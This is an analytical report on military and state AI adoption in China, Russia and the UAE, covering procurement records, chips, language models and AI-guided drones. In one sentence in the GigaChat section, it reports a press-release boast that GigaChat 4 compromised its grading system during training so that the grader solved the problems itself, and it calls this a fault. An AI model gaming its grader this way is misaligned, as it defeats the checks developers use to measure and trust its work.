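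All three types of supplier won a little over 60% of the contracts they bid for, which the researchers think challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. The figure is less informative than it looks because the 338 organisations were sampled for having won at least twice, which almost guaranteed a high success rate, and because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids.

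The data suggest that most of the PLA's AI suppliers are not the companies that build China's best models. Only five of the 338 suppliers have their headquarters in Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. The PLA seems to buy from firms that adapt AI for a particular job, and these firms can use an open-weight model without its developer's help.

The 2,090 notices with a price totalled only $535.5 million over two years, perhaps a thousandth of China's military spending. There were a fifth more notices in the last eight months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The notices exclude secret contracts, which probably include the most important projects. They probably also make the PLA look more dependent on newcomers than it is, because major weapons contracts have traditionally gone to state conglomerates without open bidding. An award notice is evidence that a contract was awarded,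 the third of the five stages of adoption, but not that the supplier delivered anything that worked.

### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposal (RFPs) come one stage earlier. Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from the same two years. They translated them with a language model, read a large subset, and went back to the Chinese text for the RFPs they analysed. They found requests for planning support, translation, data analysis, drone coordination, and the protection and monitoring of computer networks, but none for major weapons systems.

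Most of the budgets were small, and many suppliers had to finish within three to six months of signing. The researchers infer that the PLA is trying many ideas and expects little of each. They also think it publishes such detailed RFPs to reach companies it has never worked with. Yet many RFPs required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which would have ruled out DeepSeek, founded in 2023, for the whole period.

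Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests for proposals (RFPs) does not reliably show what share of requests led to a contract, because the PLA may award a contract without publishing a notice, and the researchers assembled the two collections separately. Probasco and colleagues write that the RFPs do not show whether any proposal produced a workable system, and that measuring adoption was beyond their study.

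### From ChatBIT to DeepSeek

The PLA's use of large language models first drew wide attention abroad because of an American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers had described in a paper that June. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research body. They had taken a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small number for the field. They wrote that ChatBIT beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone in the armed forces used it, so the paper is evidence only of an experiment. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop people who already had the weights.

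DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence with no such prohibition. In March a military unit in Anhui province published an RFP for a cyber training system that had to work with DeepSeek "and other large models", according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick. The RFP came about two months after R1's release, whereas at least 11 months passed between Meta's release of Llama and the ChatBIT paper. This is poor evidence that the PLA had sped up, because an RFP takes much less time to write than a research paper.

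In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia chips to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion. In August a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, draft documents and compare images, and another request was for one to coordinate a group of unmanned vehicles. The 70-billion-parameter model was probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, in which case both the chips and the underlying model were American.

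McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but their examples are all requests, and they concede that public documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. Cheung and Lau (2025) provide evidence of contracts in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. They found dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek from the six months to October 2025, and private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a computer maker in Shanxi province that mainly uses Huawei's chips. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that PLA and defence industry procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and accused the company of helping the military directly. The records alone cannot establish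 that DeepSeek helped directly, because a supplier can install its model without telling the company.

There is much less evidence of daily use, and the known examples are outside combat. The South China Morning Post reported that in March 2025 the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command announced it had installed the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors. That May, an engineer who had worked on two of China's carrier fighters said his team at a state aircraft design institute was using DeepSeek in its research. Cheung and Lau mention pilot projects but call adoption "nascent".

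The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The report is mainly about American companies' use of these models, but it has an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which conducts cyber operations. In their foreword, the chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. They conclude that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months is not much less than six, but Zhipu's publication of the weights matters more, because the Cyberspace Force could use the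 model without a contract.

The PLA also tested AI in exercises during 2026. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described these tests in its annual report of 18 November. They covered cooperation between crewed and uncrewed systems, target recognition and decision support for commanders, according to *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري* by SANA, Syria's state news agency. Exercises are closer to field use than contracts are, but organisers can choose conditions in which the equipment works.

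| Date | Event | Stage shown |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Paper on ChatBIT, based on Meta's Llama | Experiment |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Model becomes obtainable |
| March 2025 | RFP for a cyber training system that works with DeepSeek | Request |
| March 2025 | PLA hospital announces that it has installed R1 | Use, outside combat |
| May to August 2025 | RFPs for DeepSeek and Qwen in research, translation and drone coordination | Request |
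| By October 2025 | Private companies win contracts for DeepSeek tools | Contract, some pilots |
| 2026 | Exercises with AI target recognition and decision support | Trial, models not named |

Most military systems have to run offline, since units cannot send secrets to a company's servers and they expect to lose their connections in war. This favours open-weight models over more capable closed ones. Size also matters, because a model that runs on a drone must fit on a small computer. Some PLA researchers seem unsure about the sizes of the models they recommend. Cheung and Lau report that experts at an army academy thought R1 too large for small vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and both have 671 billion parameters. The experts may have had one of the smaller versions in mind. Other military researchers praised DeepSeek for using less energy in training,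 but that is of little benefit to an army that downloads the finished model.

### Nvidia chips

The PLA was already buying AI in 2020, when CSET found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records. A later CSET study found no public record of a PLA unit or state arms company ordering a high-end AI chip designed in China. It also found that the PLA bought ready-made systems from private firms and universities that themselves used American-designed chips, so a ban on sales to particular military customers was unlikely to keep the chips out.

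By 2025 the PLA was buying both Chinese and American-designed chips. 100 Trust's sales show a military market for machines with Huawei chips, and many RFPs required domestic technology. But McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024 one unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (the work of 10,000 processor cores for six weeks) and required access to Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. In July 2025 another request specified a server with Nvidia's H20. At least for research, the PLA's buyers evidently disagreed with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had argued that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips.

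These requests were for small quantities. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, and an Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two chips can hold one copy. The sixteen chips that the laboratory requested in May 2025 could run several copies and adapt them to new tasks. By comparison, DeepSeek's parent company had about 10,000 chips before it trained any of its well-known models. The published requests look like those of an organisation that uses models but doesn't plan to train a frontier one, though the PLA could be gathering more chips in secret.

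The Commission's November 2026 report found that China wants to evade export controls to get the chips "that underpin its intelligentisation drive", according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, adds that military-linked bodies sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is one of the seven arms-industry universities and is under American sanctions, recently bought H200s and rented more computing power. The Commission cited CSET's April 2026 article, so its evidence on chips is not independent of CSET's.

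In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese buyers obtained large volumes of chips legally, smuggled others and used still more through cloud services. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. Nvidia has said that export controls effectively shut it out of China's data centre market, but Reuters found Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that used Nvidia's restricted chips.

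### Training on American answers

Some Chinese military researchers also train their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for a story that AsiaOne republished as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

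In a 2025 paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on them so that it could summarise code inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close ties to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that monitors social media. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

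Both American models were old or small for the time. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and Haiku was the cheapest model of its generation. The researchers wanted a teacher model good enough for a narrow task, so even a wide American lead at the frontier would not have hindered them much. A company trying to match the latest American models would have needed far more answers from far better models.

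Not all of the papers necessarily involved copying American models. Two of the studies Reuters describes used distillation to shrink an image-recognition model so that it would fit on a drone or other small machine, and in such work the larger "teacher" model can be the researchers' own. All the papers are evidence of experiments, which are the first stage of adoption, though a patent suggests that someone expected the method to be useful.

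### What slows adoption

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so the PLA has few recordings of real combat to train models on. Chinese researchers say the shortage of varied, realistic data limits how well uncrewed systems recognise what their sensors detect, according to SANA's account of the Commission's report. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, citing a 2026 article by CSET researchers, reports that the PLA also lacks labelled images of foreign military equipment and recordings of foreign radar signals. China's facial recognition companies got their images from police cameras, but the comparable military data belongs largely to foreign armed forces. Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine may fill part of the gap, if Moscow shares it.

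PLA leaders have doubted their own commanders for years, and Chinese military media list "five incapables", including the inability to judge a situation or make operational decisions. Probasco and colleagues think this is one reason for the PLA's interest in decision support software. But an officer who cannot judge a situation is less likely to notice when the software has misjudged it. PLA researchers also have doubts about the software. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations that found DeepSeek's answers hard to reproduce on unreliable networks, and warn of small test samples and overly aggressive suggestions. Others worry that open code could make a model easier to manipulate.

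Purges have removed many of the people who would have to approve new systems. In June 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu for bribery. He had run the PLA's weapons-buying department from 2017 to 2022 and had then become defence minister. The Party expelled nine more senior officers in October 2025, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general. Officers may therefore avoid approving unfamiliar software, particularly from a company with no record of military work. The purges could also help procurement in the long run if they remove the people who were taking bribes.

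Corruption also makes official reports unreliable. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and missile silos whose lids did not open properly. The claim about water may come from a misunderstood idiom, since "add water" in Chinese can mean to pad or falsify something, but either reading implies that the military's records were wrong. AI projects are especially easy to misreport because a demonstration on prepared data looks much like a working system. A commander who wants credit for intelligentization also has an incentive not to check closely.

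Bidding fraud also makes the outside evidence harder to interpret. In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public to report corruption in procurement since October 2017, including leaks of project information and favours to particular bidders. In one common scheme, a company arranges for others to submit bids that are meant to lose. The award notice would still list three bidders, so CSET's figures may overstate competition.

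Party control of information also makes it harder to catch errors in military AI systems. Some RFPs ask for systems that follow world news and predict unrest or political crises. Others ask for tools to detect people who use virtual private networks or try to reach foreign websites, and these people may include PLA staff. An analyst who needs permission to read foreign news will find it harder to check a system's forecast. A model trained mainly on approved Chinese sources will also tend to repeat the Party's view of other countries, and an officer would take a risk by correcting it. But software that reads sensor data directly could give leaders information that subordinates had not altered, which may be part of its appeal.

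### Does the PLA buy faster than the Pentagon?

The Decoder reports that CSET's researchers contrast the PLA's rapid experiments with American procurement, which has long moved at a "glacial pace". They expect rapid experimentation to speed up learning even if individual systems fail. This is plausible, because an army that runs a hundred cheap trials in six months finds out early which ideas are useless. Soviet computer factories lacked such early feedback because they spent years on a design before any customer could complain.

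However, the three to six months in the RFPs run from the signing of a contract to the delivery of a small project. American delays are usually measured across whole programmes, from the first statement of a need to a system in service. A fair comparison would be between Chinese and American prototypes, or between their finished systems, but there is too little public information on the PLA's finished systems to make the second comparison.

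DeepSeek's R1 allows a rough estimate of the delay. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the Anhui unit published its request in March. Assuming the unit signed a contract in May and the supplier met the usual deadline, the system would have arrived between August and November 2025. That is seven to ten months after R1 and 11 to 14 months after o1-preview, not counting any time for trials or training. On this estimate, the PLA would be quick to obtain software of this kind. The supplier could also replace R1 with a newer open-weight model without starting again.

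The PLA probably remains behind the United States in using AI systems effectively once they are delivered. The CSET researchers credit the United States with advantages in computing power, technical talent and operational experience. The Commission calls the gap in computing power considerable and attributes it mainly to export controls. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, a Ukrainian account of the researchers' argument, notes that getting autonomous drones to work on a contested battlefield, training their operators and keeping the drones from hitting each other are separate problems from building them. The PLA can practise these things in exercises, but it has not fought a recent war that would have taught it how to do them.

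## Russian language models and Russian AI drones

The PLA lacks recordings of the kind of war Russia is fighting, but Russia has no AI companies comparable to China's. Its best language models trail China's, and most of them start from Chinese weights. Yet Russia launches thousands of drones with image-recognition software against Ukraine every month.

### Sberbank and GigaChat

Sberbank (Sber), Russia's largest bank, leads the national AI effort. The finance ministry owns half of the bank plus one share. In January 2025 President Putin told Sber to work more closely with Chinese partners on AI. In February 2026 he set up a commission to secure Russian language models and the computing centres, electronics and electricity they need. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and the search company Yandex. Sber has private shareholders and its own income,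 but its GigaChat models are closer to a state-run laboratory's work than any from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Russia's national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and does not present Russia as a rival at the frontier, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The strategy concentrates on applying models developed abroad. By contrast, the head of a parliamentary committee quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) counted Russia as one of three countries in the race, with China and the United States.

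Sber's paper *GigaChat Family* (2025) presented its models as built from scratch. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in his newsletter *Import AI 417* that the open-weight versions scored well below Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, while the closed ones scored suspiciously well. On one coding test, an open model scored 0.378 and the closed GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.871. The closed model was larger, which may explain part of the gap, but outsiders could not download it to check. Clark found its results on Russian-language tasks more believable.

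In late 2025 users of the chatbot voting site LM Arena ranked the best Russian model 25th on the site's Russian-language version, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

Sber has since published more comparisons. The table uses Sber's own figures from two Hugging Face model descriptions, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* and *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, and from a press release in Business Standard, *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat 4* (2026).

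| GigaChat version | Foreign model | Sber's scores (GigaChat first) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Ultra (early 2026) | DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version | 67.6 and 64.8, average of many tests |
| 3.5 Ultra (July 2026) | DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | 60.1 and 61.0, average of 15 tests |
| 4 (November 2026) | Qwen 3.5 | 86 and 82, conversation in Russian |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87 and 87, general tasks |

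The averages slightly overstate GigaChat 3.1 Ultra's lead over DeepSeek because they cover different sets of tests for each model. On the eleven tests with scores for both, the lead is 1.8 points rather than 2.8. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra nearly matched DeepSeek V3.2 at fixing software bugs, but scored less than half as much (13.5 against 29.2) on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks.

Sber had put GigaChat 3.5 online by mid-July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5*. DeepSeek V3.2 was then about seven months old, and ForkLog's *DeepSeek unveils a rival to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had already shown its successor, V4, on 24 April. GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November. If it really equals V4 Pro, it is again seven months behind DeepSeek. The American evaluator CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind American models, so a reasonable estimate of GigaChat's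 lag behind those models is about 15 months. The lag may well be longer, since Sber chose the tests.

Sber compared GigaChat 4 only with open-weight models. For programming, it named three that GigaChat had beaten, none of them from DeepSeek. Some of the chosen rivals are weak at difficult work. On a test of tax work in *DAYJOB*, published by the training-data supplier Surge AI, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9%, compared with 38.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The press release also boasts that GigaChat 4 compromised its grading system during training and that the grader then solved the mathematics problems itself, which most laboratories would call a fault.

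### Chinese weights under Russian names

Yandex trained its models starting from the finished weights of Alibaba's Qwen, rather than from random weights as developers normally do. Its documentation says this took an order of magnitude less time for its newer model, Alice AI. Tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, summarised by bne IntelliNews, found that models from the bank T-Bank, the phone company MTS and the online retailer Wildberries also build on Qwen. Russian companies can download Chinese weights on the day of their release, whereas Soviet engineers had to rebuild IBM's machines with different parts.

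GigaChat is the exception, though its developers told the newspaper that DeepSeek V3 had inspired it. GigaChat 3.1 uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced. Sber also trained its models on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text, but did not name the models that generated it.

Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54% of the text on its business platform, Qwen 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold in a year. If all of Yandex's own models on the platform descend from Qwen, models of Chinese origin processed almost 89% of the text.

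### Chips, money and people

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan stopped selling advanced chips to Russia in 2022. By 2024 Russian imports of graphics processors and other chips needed for AI had fallen 84% from their pre-war level, according to the Wall Street Journal's analysis of trade data. The share of these imports from China and Hong Kong rose from 22% in 2021 to 92%.

That rise mostly reflects the collapse in other imports. For every 100 units Russia imported before the war, 22 came from China and Hong Kong. By 2024 it imported only 16, about 15 of them from China and Hong Kong, so imports from there also fell by a third. Official trade data miss some smuggling. India also became an important route, and its exports to Russia included servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. But Novaya Gazeta reported that unofficial imports had since shrunk from thousands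 of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

Sber evidently still has some restricted chips. Its entry for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra on the Russian benchmark MERA lists 32 Nvidia H100s, which Russia cannot legally buy from the United States. In May 2026 the bank said it was looking for Chinese chips, but Chinese manufacturers supply their domestic market first. Russian chipmakers hope to make 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while American companies are moving to two nanometres.

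Russian developers are just as short of money. Vedomosti (2026), a Russian business daily, reported an expert estimate that Sber's newest flagship model cost 4 to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 to $75 million) to develop. All Russian companies together can spend $1.5 to $2.5 billion on AI hardware, while four American companies plan at least $635 billion of capital spending in 2026. Russian AI start-ups raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024.

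Russian officials say that at least 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022 and have not returned. Anna Fedosova, a former Russian tech worker who now runs a start-up in Prague, guesses that 70 to 80% of the most talented AI workers have gone. Some of those who left have done well. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up Nebius in the Netherlands, and in 2025 it signed a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with computing power.

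Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's lag on weak property rights and the concentration of power, and calls GigaChat a niche product, mainly for the state sector. These conditions explain why founders leave, but they can't fully explain the lag, because China's courts and politics offer entrepreneurs little more protection and China has DeepSeek. Russia differs from China more clearly in its market size, its supply of chips and investors, and being at war.

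### The 2026 law on sovereign models

Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) explains that the law covers models with at least a billion parameters and creates two categories. A Russian developer must control a "sovereign" model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it completely. A "national" model may contain openly licensed foreign parts. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a government check for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Stricter rules on which models qualify follow in March 2027.

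By these definitions, Yandex's Qwen-based models could be at most "national", and GigaChat is the only well-known candidate for "sovereign". Even GigaChat has run on American chips. Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the software company InfoWatch, complained that the law would cement the monopoly of Sber and Yandex. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's "Sovereign AI" Plan* (2026) reports that Rosneft, the state oil company, doubted that the draft law's models were feasible. The outlet is Ukrainian and was citing another newspaper, but Rosneft had no obvious reason to embarrass the ministry behind the bill.

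Putin has said that defence must rely exclusively on Russian AI, but military developers are adapting foreign models such as Mistral, Qwen and Llama to run inside closed networks, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. This work is at an early stage. Russian military specialists rate their language software at one to three on a nine-point readiness scale, where nine means proven in use, and their image and sound recognition at six to nine. Commanders would have plenty of use for language models, since paperwork takes up more than half of their planning time.

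### What recognition software does on a drone

An operator normally steers an attack drone by watching its video over a radio link. The link is most likely to fail near the target, where jammers are active and the drone is flying low. Onboard recognition lets the drone finish the attack without the link. A small computer runs a neural network that picks out objects in each camera image, a tracking program follows one of them from image to image, and the autopilot steers towards it. Engineers train the network beforehand on larger machines, so the drone only has to run it, and the network is very small compared with GigaChat.

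Drones vary in how much their software decides. In the cheap Russian drone Molniya ("lightning"), a person selects the target and the software tracks a moving shape that stands out from its background, without identifying whether it is a tank or a tractor. More advanced software also recognises types of vehicle and aims for weak points. With the most autonomous software, the drone searches for and chooses the target itself.

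### The Lancet

The Lancet is a small drone that circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Its maker, ZALA Aero, belongs to the Kalashnikov arms group's network of companies and also sells drones for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), an article published by the US Army War College, reports that Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% by mid-2024 and that independent trackers had documented about 2,800 strikes.

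The hit rate is a claim by one side in a war. It is probably based on strikes whose video someone chose to keep, and crews have little reason to publish misses. A hit does not always destroy the target. The figure also does not measure how well the software works, because people steered many of the drones.

There is little evidence of how much the Lancet does by itself. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which takes over the final approach of an attack. CSIS links this feature to IRRA, the software on ZALA's civilian drones, because the names are similar. ZALA also reports that the Lancet has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video of one such strike thought a person had steered the drone throughout.

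Ruzic reports that Lancets used smuggled Nvidia Jetson modules for targeting. Nvidia sells these palm-sized computers for robots and smart cameras. Ukrainian examiners have found an older Jetson in a ZALA reconnaissance drone, and the newer Jetson Orin in an Iranian-designed Shahed and the V2U.

### The V2U

The V2U goes further than the Lancet. It carries up to three kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres. Examined wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, with Chinese motors and batteries. Its recognition software is reportedly YOLOv5, a network publicly available since 2020. Nvidia began selling Orin modules in 2022, and the V2U was in combat by May 2025, so adoption took up to three years. That is not fast for an army at war, but sanctions would have added to the delay.

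V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been involved. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other radio link. A drone without a link must find its own target or fly to fixed coordinates, and the V2U's onboard computer and software suggest that it finds its own target. CSIS therefore concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

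CSIS's account of the drones' behaviour is less certain. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. But versions from the following two months still had modems, so a person may have directed that attack. CSIS also suggests the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

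### Western makers and Chinese shippers

Trade data trace most of Russia's foreign parts to China, but Ukrainian military intelligence, which keeps a public database of parts from captured and crashed weapons, has found few Chinese ones among those useful for AI. CSIS identified 705 parts useful for AI from drones: 465 processors, 122 memory chips and 118 sensors. Companies based in the United States made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory chips and 38% of the sensors.

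| Source | What it counts | What decides the country | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Vima (Wall Street Journal) | Russian imports of AI chips, 2024 | Where the shipment came from | 92%, including Hong Kong |
| CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* (2026) | Russian imports of sensitive goods, 2025 | Where the shipment came from | 84.6% |
| CSIS, drone study | 705 AI-related parts in drones | Where the maker has its headquarters | under 9% |

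Most of the difference arises because the first two rows classify parts by shipping route and the third by maker. A Jetson that a Hong Kong dealer sells to a Moscow importer counts as Chinese in the first two rows and American in the third. If the same mix of parts lay behind all three figures, more than three-quarters of Russia's supply would be foreign products passing through China. CSIS's study of partner aid describes this kind of trade, in which intermediary companies forward Western parts and some Chinese factories make them.

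The remaining difference comes from what each source counts. The sensitive goods are counted by value, $4.98 billion in total, and include metal-cutting machines and batteries, which Chinese companies make in large numbers. The wreckage figures count each part once, whatever it cost. They leave out motors, airframes and batteries, where China's share is probably much higher, and include every processor that could run AI software. Some parts may also date from before the war. No source traces a chip from its maker to a crashed drone, so the explanation is well supported but not proven.

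China therefore has strong control over Russia's supply of these parts, although it does not make most of them. It could cut off that supply, but if it then offered only its own chips, Russia would have to redesign most of its systems.

### Garages, volunteers and state orders

Private workshops and volunteers have built many of Russia's most effective drones. Civilian engineers built the Molniya from foam and plywood in garages. It reached the front by May 2024, and the state then paid for mass production and put the company Sudoplatov in charge. The first version cost about $300 and a later one with satellite communications about $5,000, compared with $30,000 to $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Every mass-produced Molniya now has the basic recognition software.

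An unknown developer created the targeting program Glaz/Groza ("eye" and "thunderstorm") around 2023. The drone operator marks a target on the video, and the program works out its coordinates and the settings for the guns, which cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. By August 2025 drone and artillery units were using it widely, and an army artillery academy was teaching it. Volunteer schools such as Project Archangel, which has centres in about 20 cities, train operators and pass the operators' complaints to engineers.

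The state pays for mass production, and its aviation institutes give arms companies free software for training recognition networks. In 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a database of drone strikes that links video to each pilot's personal number. The database is meant to make results harder to fake and to supply pictures for training AI. But much of what is known about it comes from an official video that was probably propaganda.

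Companies that depend on military orders have done worse. Kronshtadt, a private company that relied on government contracts, promised drone swarms from 2021, but nobody has confirmed their use in combat. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its large Orion drone, and examiners found no advanced onboard computer in it. By August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. ZALA, by contrast, could draw on civilian customers for money and training data. One failed company and a few successes are too few cases to establish a rule, especially since failed garage projects leave no record.

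### Does Ukraine innovate and Russia scale?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) argues that Ukraine has typically innovated first and that Russia often copies its ideas and scales them more effectively. The case it examines in detail fits this pattern fairly well. Ukraine expanded its "Drone Line", a group of drone units reinforcing the front, in late 2024 and early 2025. That summer a Russian army adopted the name for a different scheme, which divided 32 kilometres of front into 18 sectors for drone crews. By the end of the summer a group of Russian armies was using the scheme, and by autumn that group had about 1,700 crews. Russia expanded the idea within months, but it had copied little more than the name and the aim, and it did not break through the front.

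Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Russia followed by announcing its own that December. Russia also copies friendly countries. It adopted Iran's Shahed drone, now makes nearly 90% of its own version at home, and finished an order for 6,000 ahead of schedule.

The finding does not hold for battlefield software, which Ukraine both invented and scaled while Russia was slow to do either. Ukrainian volunteers began Delta, a shared live map of the battlefield, in 2016, and it was in use throughout the armed forces by August 2024. Ukraine's artillery software, Kropyva, reached 90 to 95% of artillery units. Russia announced its equivalent of Delta, called Svod, in August 2025, and by mid-2026 it was still underdeveloped and far from widespread. Russian military scholars had put the delay at 1.5 to 2 years.

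The contest is closer in AI-guided drones. By early 2025, a few months before the first reports of Russia's V2U, Ukraine was using Bumblebee drones, which can complete an attack on their own. Ruzic says the Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring. If CSIS has interpreted the V2U's wreckage correctly, Russia may still have been the first to use a drone that chooses its own targets. Russia seems to be best at scaling up cheap hardware that factories can mass-produce and tactics that commanders can order.

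### Rigid institutions

CSIS's study of partner aid attributes Russia's weakness in software to its command structure. Russia easily absorbs supplies that fit existing habits, such as shells and chips, but struggles with those that require people to work differently. Its forces buy Chinese satellite images, for instance, but cannot process them fast enough to strike moving targets. In June 2026, Ukrainian operators received coordinates about 15 minutes after a commercial satellite took the picture, without waiting for a central review.

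A Russian strike usually needs battalion approval, and staff officers named the wait for it as the main delay between finding a target and firing. In the Ukrainian military, companies, platoons and even squads can often decide. Glaz/Groza speeds up the calculations but does not change who can approve a strike.

Russia was slow to build its own alternative to Starlink, the American satellite internet service. Russian units used Starlink illicitly for years, although analysts had described the dependence as a weakness. When SpaceX cut them off in February 2026, they fell back on a Russian network of four satellites that could not carry drone video. Russia launched the first 16 satellites of a replacement in March, with a goal of 156 by the end of the year.

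In 2024 the authorities also banned Discord, a gaming chat program that units relied on to share drone video and coordinate attacks, though there was no comparable replacement. Many units kept using it through virtual private networks, which hide their location.

The Russian military is not entirely rigid. In August 2024 Belousov set up Rubicon, an elite drone unit that also trains others, and it helped drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. CSIS attributes its creation to Chinese fibre-optic cable, which lets an operator steer a drone by wire and so avoid jamming. But Ukrainian strikes closed Russia's only fibre-optic plant in April 2025, eight months after Rubicon was founded, so Chinese cable better explains how the unit kept operating than how it began. Rubicon drew its experts from ordinary units, which may have weakened them. Some contract soldiers still reach the front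 after three weeks of training.

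## The United Arab Emirates' state-funded models

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is rich, faces none of the sanctions that cut Russia off from advanced chips, and has paid for its own language models for several years. Its models still trail the frontier, which suggests that shortages of money and chips are not the only reason state-led AI lags. The Emirati models ranked near the top of the open-weight models in 2023, had fallen far behind by January 2026, and partly caught up that September. Over the same period Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, invested in American AI companies and offered them sites for data centres.

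### The institute, the university and the company

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state-run laboratory, makes the Falcon models. It is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*.

The state-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models. In May 2025 it set up an Institute of Foundation Models with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, presumably because many of the engineers it wants would not move to the Gulf.

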